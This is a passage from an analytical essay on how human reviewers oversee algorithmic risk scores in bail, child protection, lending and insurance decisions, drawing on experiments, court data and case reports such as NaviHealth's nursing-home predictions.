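No explanation did significantly better than the score alone, although participants said most of them were moderately useful. When the score was wrong, people who saw the freer counterfactuals predicted significantly better than people who saw only the score. But they closed less of the gap overall, so they presumably did worse when the score was right. One participant complained that the counterfactuals showed what would have led to another score but gave no reasons for the actual one.

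In a more encouraging result than Green and Chen's, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that participants relied on the algorithm more if it had been more accurate on their own 30 defendants. This held in every group that saw the score, with or without an explanation. The analysis left out the 17% of participants who had moved away from the score or beyond it. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was still unrelated to how accurate those forecasts were.

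Explanations can also do harm. *AI Watchdog* and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* both cite experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong advice. A fluent explanation can make a bad recommendation look already checked. In the hotel review experiment, the people who became worse at telling right advice from wrong under a deadline were those with written explanations.

Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task from scratch, according to *AI Watchdog*, which reports five experiments with 731 participants in total. For a risk score, the effort depends on what the reviewer is checking. If the screen shows that two missed court dates raised the score, she can find out in a minute whether both belong to this defendant, but she can't find out at her desk whether they justify a risk of 40%. An explanation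 that lists the inputs should therefore help staff find wrong data, which the screeners in Allegheny had to do without seeing any inputs, but it gives them little help in judging the forecast.

### Showing uncertainty

In one version of the meal experiment, the screen also showed the AI's confidence level when it was low. People who saw this did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and its explanation.

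The idea is more complicated for risk scores, because a probability already expresses uncertainty about what the person will do. But it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A model may give two defendants a 30% risk, one because 3,000 of 10,000 similar people missed court and the other because 6 of 20 did. By the formula used earlier, the standard error is about half a percentage point for the first figure and 10 points for the second. From a warning on the second score, the reviewer would learn that her own knowledge could count for more than usual. The warning would take seconds to read and appear only occasionally, so reviewers might still heed it when they are busy, but the meal experiment did not test such a warning.

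### Telling reviewers what the score leaves out

Reviewers are most useful when they have private information, which the algorithm lacks, but they often use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have private information.

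Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and these predictions are correct given the recorded facts. A planner would have predicted 80 for each from the same facts. She also knows that the second product will have a promotion worth 60 extra units, so she forecasts 140 for it. If she always averages her forecast with the algorithm's, she answers 90 for the first product and 120 for the second. The best answers were 100 and 160. She relied on the algorithm too little for the first product, where she had no extra information, and too much for the second, where she did.

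If *w* is the weight she gives the algorithm, her error is

(1 − *w*) × (her reading of the shared facts − the algorithm's) − *w* × (the effect of her private information)

With *w* at 0.5, this gives 0.5 × (80 − 100), or −10, for the first product and −10 − 30, or −40, for the second. A larger *w* shrinks the first part of the error and increases the second. No single weight can remove both parts, so telling staff to trust the score more, or less, doesn't solve the problem.

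For the same reason, a person's average reliance is not very informative. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of cancer risk in which family doctors moved 54% of the way. Either figure could come from reviewers who sensibly ignore the score in some cases and adopt it in others, or from reviewers who average it with their own estimate every time.

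In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues had online participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. The tendency to average increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they could not see how it weighed those facts. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%.

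Under this rule, a call screener would start from the score, look for facts it can't include, and change the assessment only for those. In the example, the planner would start at 100 and add 60 for the promotion. The rule also prevents double counting, and it would have helped the Douglas County staff who explained away high scores by citing facts the model didn't use.

Nobody can list everything a model leaves out, but a short list of the facts it uses, with a reminder of the most important omissions, such as the current allegation, is probably enough. Staff would learn the list once, so it would add almost no time per case. A reviewer who adjusts only for facts missing from the list will not question the listed facts, some of which may be wrong. As an exception to this rule, she should still correct any listed fact that is false.

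The evidence comes from sales forecasts, where the effect of private information is relatively easy to estimate. A planner may know roughly how much a promotion raises sales, but a screener who learns that the accused adult has moved out has no estimate of how much this lowers the risk. The list shows which facts to adjust for, but she has to judge the size of the adjustment herself.

### Training and practice

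Most training on risk scores is a few hours of instruction at the start. People learn very little about probabilities from feedback on single outcomes, and such feedback did not help Green and Chen's participants.

Staff could instead see the results of many cases together. Every few months, for example, a loan officer could see that 13 of the 64 applicants she approved with a 20% risk failed to repay, and that the 30 whose forecasts she had raised to 40% failed to repay no more often than the rest. This would correct her false belief that those 30 were riskier, which the result of a single loan could not do. If five reviewers each spent an hour a month on this, it would take less than 1% of the agency's reviewing time. They would do it away from the queue, though managers tend to cancel training when they are busy.

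The evidence for this is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Repeated reminders of the base rate did little to help Lin's participants predict violent crime. They did much better only when they saw the outcome of each case. People may therefore ignore a table of results too, and may need to go through the cases one at a time before they see the total. The loan officer would also still learn nothing about the applicants she refused.

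Seeded test cases can train reviewers as well as measure their performance, if the software tells them what the error was right after each case. Practice suits data errors because they have a definite answer and reviewers can learn the signs, such as a record of zeros for a family with a thick file. It might also interrupt the long runs of good advice that, in Spatola's account, lead people to stop checking. If one case in 100 is a practice case, the agency with 3,000 cases a week would spend six hours a week on 30 full practice reviews. Practice can also make reviewers too suspicious, so the seeded cases should include correct recommendations, and reviewers should be told when they have overridden one.

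### Fitting the advice to the reviewer

All of these changes ask reviewers to do more or to do something different. Selective review uses reviewers only where they are likely to help, either by sending them fewer cases or by changing when the algorithm makes a recommendation and what it recommends.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, set out a theory of how to design recommendations so that people and algorithms together decide better than either does alone. They cite a survey of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and the two combined on the same task. The combination did best in only 16. They think one reason is that designers optimise a recommendation as if it were the final decision, when its purpose is to change what a person decides.

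In their model, an algorithm can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. The manager has a decision in mind for each possibility. They assume that a recommendation never pushes her in the opposite direction, so that she wouldn't reject someone because the algorithm said to hire. For any applicant, she then behaves in one of two ways. She either ignores the recommendation and decides as she would have without it, or complies with it. The expected loss from her decisions is

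E[ℓ(*Y*, *R*) if she gets a recommendation and complies; ℓ(*Y*, *D*) otherwise]

where *Y* is whether the applicant is good, *R* is the recommendation, *D* is the manager's own decision when she gets no recommendation, and ℓ is the cost of a mistake. The recommendation appears only in the first part. A bad recommendation does no damage in cases where she would ignore it anyway, so the designer should choose the recommendations that are best for the cases in which she would comply.

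They tested this on 1,083 online participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60% of those for sales jobs and 40% of those for communications jobs. The algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Either piece of information, used perfectly, would have made 76% of decisions correct.

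| Algorithm | Recommends hiring | Recommends against | Silent | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | All | 69.5% |
| Most accurate by itself | B, C, D, E | A | | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent where people may know better | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Fitted to the jobs where people are unsure | B, C, D | A, E | | 81.6% |
| Fitted and sometimes silent | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

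The algorithm with the best results differs from the most accurate one only in advising against type E applicants. At least half of all type E applicants were good, so an algorithm working alone should hire them. But the engineers accounted for this, and fewer than half of the type E applicants for the other two jobs were good. Advising against type E was therefore right more often than not for those two jobs. It was wrong for the engineers but did little harm, because participants mostly knew to hire them whatever the algorithm advised. Participants who received this advice did better than either people or the algorithm could alone.

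The best version never withheld a recommendation, so the main result supports fitting the advice to the reviewer's weak points rather than withholding it. But the versions that withheld some recommendations also beat the most accurate algorithm. In theory, the version that combined both approaches should have been the best, since a perfectly rational person using it would make only one mistake in 25. Participants did no better with it than with the simpler version that only fitted the advice. Of the 961 people who had an algorithm, 376 incorrectly answered at least one question about how it worked, and in that group most differences between versions were too noisy to be significant. Busy staff would have to understand a system whose advice sometimes differs from its own best prediction.

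The experiment was also unusually favourable to this approach. Participants could see a chart of the whole applicant pool, so they knew exactly when their own information was enough to decide a case. The designers knew this too, whereas a real agency doesn't know what information its staff have. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on cases in which people made mistakes when they decided without advice, assuming that people follow advice more often where they do badly on their own. That requires records of unaided decisions with known outcomes. Courts have outcomes only for the defendants they released, and an office that has used a score for ten years may have no recent unaided decisions.

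### Giving advice only when the reviewer wants it

In a study of radiologists by Lebovitz and colleagues, cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), two of three departments stopped using the AI's findings because reconciling them with their own was too demanding. People might therefore pay more attention to an algorithm's advice in hard cases if it gave none in easy ones. In an experiment by Noti and Chen (2023), cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, people relied more on advice that the algorithm gave only some of the time, and withholding it in the right cases made their forecasts more accurate.

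An office could also let reviewers decide when to look at the score. This saves time, but it works only if people are unsure when they are likely to be wrong. A screener who has confidently misread a family's situation would not ask for the score that might have made her reconsider. The participants who predicted rearrest were no more accurate when they were more confident, and the national security professionals in Logg's study gave little weight to advice even when it would have helped.

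### Sending people fewer cases

The agency could instead automate decisions when the algorithm's confidence is high and send the remaining cases to staff. In these invented figures, the agency has 150 hours a week and a full review takes 12 minutes, as before. Reviewers override 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones.

| | Cases | Wrong | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
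| Algorithm unsure, staff review | 750 | 210 | 126 | 27 | 111 |
| Algorithm confident, no review | 2,250 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| All cases | 3,000 | 300 | 126 | 27 | 201 |

Selective review, which took 150 hours, left fewer errors than reviewing a random quarter of cases in the same time (289 errors) or reviewing every case in 600 hours (255 errors). Reviewing every case does worse because only 4% of recommendations are wrong in the cases where the model is confident, so these reviewers would correct 54 errors there and introduce 108.

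However, no one reviews the 90 confident errors made each week. An algorithm can also be confident because its data are wrong. If a database fault makes another 100 confident recommendations wrong, no reviewer sees them, errors rise to 301, and none of the agency's figures on its reviewers change. Allegheny's screeners limited the damage from a similar fault because they still read the referrals themselves.

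A partial remedy is to add a random 5% of the confident cases to the queue without marking them. This takes about 22 of the 150 hours. The sample would contain four or five wrong recommendations in a normal week, and nine or ten after the fault. Staff would miss some of these, but a colleague who checked their overrides against the original records should notice a change within a few weeks.

The algorithm's confidence also doesn't reliably identify the cases where people can help. Its confidence may be low because a defendant's future is hard to predict, in which case the judge will probably be unsure too. It may also be high for a family whose situation changed yesterday. A child protection agency would do better to let staff hear every call, then reserve the longer discussion for calls with important new information. Where the law restricts fully automated decisions, it also limits which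 cases an office can leave to the algorithm. California's and Arizona's insurance rules let software approve claims by itself, which allows one kind of selective review.

### Which changes have the best evidence?

None of these experiments combined trained staff, risk scores and a real queue, so the ranking below is a judgement about which results are most likely to hold for professionals with heavy caseloads.

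| Rank | Change | Time per case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the facts the score uses, and adjust only for others | Almost none | Large gains in online forecasting; fits the Colorado trial |
| 2 | Selective review with random checks, or advice fitted to the reviewer | Saves time or adds none | Clear gain from fitted advice in simulated hiring; the case for routing is mainly arithmetic |
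| 3 | Record one's own forecast first | A minute or more | Less bad advice followed under a timer; little or no gain in predicting rearrest |
| 4 | Force a pause or a click | Up to 30 seconds | Helped with visible errors in meals; forcing functions failed with violence risk |
| 5 | Practice on seeded cases, feedback on many cases at once | None for feedback; extra cases for practice | Indirect |
| 6 | Explain the score or show the AI's confidence | Seconds | No overall gain over simpler displays; explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong advice |

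The list of facts comes first partly because of the Colorado teams, who had learned in training that the score left out the current call. They worked with real families and a steady flow of referrals. The trial tested the score, not the training, so it can't show that the list made the difference. But busy staff are unlikely to drop the list first, because it gives them fewer facts to consider.

Selective review ranks second because a badly chosen rule can hide errors from reviewers completely, whereas a badly written list only fails to help them. It would rank higher if the only aim were to save time. Explanations rank last because experiments have tested them directly and found little benefit. They may still be worth having for other reasons, such as letting a defendant challenge a false entry in his record.

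## What must an organisation provide for review to be meaningful?

A call screener can learn which facts a score leaves out, but only managers can give her more time to look for them, let her see records that her employer withholds, and protect her from punishment if she overrides the score.

### How many reviewers does the work need?

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) is a case study of child welfare staff. Sixteen participants (80%) said they could not use the algorithms as intended because of organisational constraints, such as too little time and too many cases. These are self-reports and don't show whether the staff's decisions suffered.

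An agency has to know how long a proper review takes before it can calculate how many reviewers it needs. It can't get this from its records if staff are already rushed, because the records show only how long reviews take now. A better method is to time a few experienced reviewers on a random sample of cases, with no target to meet. They may need a week or two to slow down, since the participants in Swaroop's experiment kept much of their speed after the timer was removed. Planting test cases with known errors would show whether the reviewers are then working slowly enough to catch mistakes.

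Suppose 750 cases a week need review and the measured average is 20 minutes per case. That is 250 hours of work, which requires nine reviewers if each has 30 hours a week for it. But if these reviewers are busy nearly all the time, the queue will be very long. If the agency plans for them to be busy 80% of the time, each can do 24 hours of reviewing a week, so the agency needs 11 reviewers.

Setting each reviewer a target number of cases can undo this planning. If the target is three cases an hour, a reviewer who spends 50 minutes on a difficult family has to take 30 minutes from other families or miss the target. In Grimon and Mills's trial, nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, so the target would discourage the most valuable work. To see whether the team is keeping up, managers can track its backlog instead.

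### What if there aren't enough reviewers?

An agency that is short of time can hire more people, review fewer cases, use the tool for fewer decisions, or stop using it.

An agency should find out where review helps before it hires more reviewers. In the earlier example, an agency with five reviewers would need 15 more to review every case, yet the original five would prevent over twice as many errors by reviewing only the cases where the algorithm was unsure. If an agency has too few people to cover the cases where review helps, it has a good reason to hire more.

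If some cases have to go unreviewed, managers should choose which ones and disclose their choice. Otherwise, each tired reviewer makes that choice alone, and the records wrongly list every case as reviewed.

Using the tool for fewer decisions saves less time than it appears to, because staff still have to decide the other cases without a score. For example, a child protection agency could show scores only for complicated referrals, but this helps only if staff can decide the simpler ones quickly.

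Stopping use of the tool makes sense if hurried reviewers make its decisions worse and it isn't good enough to decide alone. The agency should judge this option by how well its staff would decide without a score in their actual working conditions, not ideal ones. In Colorado, children seem to have come to more harm when the teams had no score.

### What does a reviewer risk by disagreeing?

A reviewer with plenty of time may still follow a recommendation because it protects her from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence that this happens in Kentucky.

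In 2011, Kentucky's court officers scored defendants' risk from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge over the phone whether it was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then decided on bail within a few minutes. That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

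The recommendation seems to have done more than inform judges about risk. Judges could already ask for the risk level, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk defendants. The analysis covered about 131,000 cases.

The recommendation may not have caused all of this rise, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright compared defendants who scored just below 14 with those who scored 14 or just above. Before the law, those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, and afterwards they were 12.7 points more likely. The difference, 6.2 points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation. Albright also estimated that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting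 for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail, so in borderline cases the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. In a March 2024 draft, Albright had estimated this increase at 50%.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people will see it as her mistake, but if state law recommended the release, she can point to the legislature. This would explain why lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would have known that these people were low-risk without a recommendation.

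However, judges may also have followed the recommendation because they took it to be what the state wanted, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason. The data can't separate these motives from fear of blame. The figures from before the law also cover less than three months.

Albright cites a study of the opposite change, in which US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their tool (Hausman, 2024). The release rate fell by 50%, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

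Kentucky's judges were still free to disagree with the tool. If lenient decisions rose by 15 points, from 31% to 46%, judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of the cases where it applied. They may have used this freedom unevenly across racial groups. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the state's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

### When disagreeing is too costly

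McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use a theoretical model to show how the fear of departing from a recommendation can make decisions worse. A judge chooses between detaining a defendant and releasing him. Detaining someone who would have behaved well has a cost of *a*, and releasing someone who misbehaves has a cost of *b*. The judge should release a defendant if his risk of misbehaving is no higher than

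*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Now suppose the tool recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and he misbehaves, she also suffers a personal cost of *d*, such as an audit or hostile headlines. She will then release him only if his risk is no higher than

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *d* is 2, her limit falls from 50% to 25%. Suppose she puts the risk at 40% after considering both the recommendation and what she has learned in court. She will detain the defendant even though she believes releasing him would be better, so the court gains nothing from what she learned.

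As *d* grows, the judge departs from the recommendation only when she is almost certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then be worse than none. They suggest that the tool should less often recommend the option people are afraid to override, and should make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Managers can act more directly by reducing *d*. For example, they could investigate a bad outcome in the same way whether the reviewer followed the tool or overrode it.

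In the model, the judge would otherwise make the best possible use of what she knows, so any additional pressure to conform makes decisions worse. But real reviewers often override predictions for bad reasons, and some pressure might prevent more bad overrides than good ones.

Public pressure doesn't seem to have this benefit. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

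### Targets for agreeing with the algorithm

Some managers have reportedly punished staff for departing from a prediction. NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in a nursing home. Its case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Employees who didn't follow the predictions almost exactly risked losing their jobs, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

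For one 85-year-old patient, Frances Walter, the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and 1% of that is four hours. Even if the predictions are right on average, individual recovery times vary. If they follow a bell curve around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 days, only about 3% of such patients will be ready to leave within four hours of the predicted time. The 1% target applied to patients overall, so a case manager could give one patient an extra week, but would then have to cut seven days from other patients' stays.

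UnitedHealth denies that it used the tool to decide coverage. It told Healthcare Dive that it bases these decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients have sued, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions.

### Who gets the blame?

Reviewers can also get the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person operating the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

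One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automated system had information about the water level, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

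Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but argues that the control room's designers and the managers also deserved blame. A filter had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

A loan officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button can't tell whether the score is based on somebody else's debts. Her employer should let her see the facts behind the score and the original records, and let her contact people who know the applicant. It should also record what she could see and how much time she had, so that anyone investigating a bad decision can check whether she had a fair chance of preventing it.

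But information is of little use if reviewers don't act on it. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, reported on the case of Frances Walter. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A medical director at NaviHealth nevertheless cited the 16.6-day prediction in asserting that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. More than a year later, a federal judge called that decision "at best, speculative".

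### Who should be allowed to override?

Some reviewers override predictions much better than others, but it is hard to give only the best the authority to override, because an individual's record is usually too noisy to identify them, and among bail judges, experience did not predict skill.

An organisation could instead let the reason for an override determine who may make it. Any reviewer could act alone to correct a false record or to take account of an important fact that the tool lacks. A reviewer who interprets the same facts differently would need a colleague to agree.

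Suppose reviewers override 85 of 1,000 recommendations because they read the same facts differently, correcting 40 errors and introducing 45. The office would be better off without these overrides. Now suppose each override needs a colleague's approval, and colleagues approve 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The office then corrects 32 errors and introduces 18. At 12 minutes each, the second opinions take 17 hours. These approval rates are invented, and colleagues who share the reviewers' mistaken beliefs would approve more of the bad overrides.

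Requiring a second opinion also makes overriding harder. This matters most when the rule applies in only one direction, as in Allegheny County, where only closing a high-scoring case needs a supervisor's approval. The difference may be deliberate, since missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. But a manager who wants neutral review should make it as easy to close a high-scoring case as to investigate a low-scoring one. Spatola also argues that reviewers must be able to use their right to override in practice.

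### How can overrides lead to repairs?

An organisation needs someone who collects reviewers' reasons for overriding the tool and has the authority to have it repaired. Without that person, ten reviewers can correct the same fault in ten files and help ten people, but the tool will keep making the same mistake.

Reviewers can choose a reason for an override from a short menu in seconds, with options such as "wrong person's record" or "missing history", and the recorded reasons make patterns easy to see. Suppose about two overrides a week normally cite missing history. If such overrides occur independently, eight or more should occur by chance in only about one week in 900, so a week like that would be a good reason to check the database. Such a menu might have revealed the zeros in Allegheny's data sooner, although the screeners there may not have known that any inputs were missing.

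If the check finds a fault, the organisation should stop using the affected scores, reconsider decisions that relied on them, and tell reviewers what it found. Staff who never hear back will probably stop giving useful reasons.

Engineers should not simply retrain the model to agree with the overrides. In the example above, more than half of the overrides were wrong before a colleague checked them, so retraining on them would have taught the model more mistakes than corrections. Engineers can use the overrides to decide where to look for a fault, but somebody still has to check the records or the outcomes.

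There is little evidence about how well these arrangements work. Kentucky's law is a rare case in which researchers have measured a change's effect on real decisions, mainly by how often judges required bail. There seem to be no studies that compare an agency's errors before and after it hired more reviewers, dropped a target or set up a route for repairs.

### Would it be better to automate?

If tests show that reviewers correct no more errors than they introduce, an organisation could let the algorithm decide alone. It would then audit the results and let people appeal to a human.

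There is a serious case for letting the algorithm decide without human review. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that letting an algorithm decide on bail could reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. Automation would also free money for audits. If 10% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 would usually estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. At 12 minutes per file, auditing the sample would take 80 hours, whereas reviewing 3,000 cases a week takes 600 hours each week. The organisation would also find it harder to avoid responsibility if it had no reviewer to blame.

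But auditors face the selective labels problem too, since they can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants its algorithm would refuse, but a child protection agency can't leave children in possible danger to test its tool.

Appeals can't fill the gap, because they are at least as rare here as Cigna expected. Only 0.2% of policyholders appeal UnitedHealth's denials, according to The Hospitalist's report on the lawsuit. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the plaintiffs claim that over 90% of appeals against denials based on the algorithm succeed. If both figures are right and apply to 100,000 denials, about 200 people appeal and at least 180 win. Those wins would show that 180 denials were wrong, but almost nothing about the 99,800 that nobody appealed. People with strong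 cases may be more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far below 90%.

Appeals can also come too late. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost at the first two of Medicare's five appeal stages and had a nursing home bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that her insurer should pay. Ross and Herman also quote a lawyer who says patients aren't told about the algorithm's report, and who often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

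The most important objection to abolishing review is that reviewers may add nothing because their employer has made it impossible to add anything. If staff have three minutes per case, can't see the records and risk their jobs by disagreeing, a test will show that their review is useless, but not what they could do with 20 minutes and the whole file. An organisation should test review under reasonable conditions before abolishing it, unless those conditions would cost more than the errors they prevent.

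Automation is most defensible when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, outcomes soon become known, and anyone who objects can quickly reach a person who can change the decision. Approving routine insurance claims meets these conditions better than refusing them does. Bail and child protection decisions don't meet them, because a needless week in jail can't be undone and a child may come to serious harm before anyone appeals. An agency that wants to remove its reviewers should have to provide at least as much evidence as Green would require for adopting the tool.
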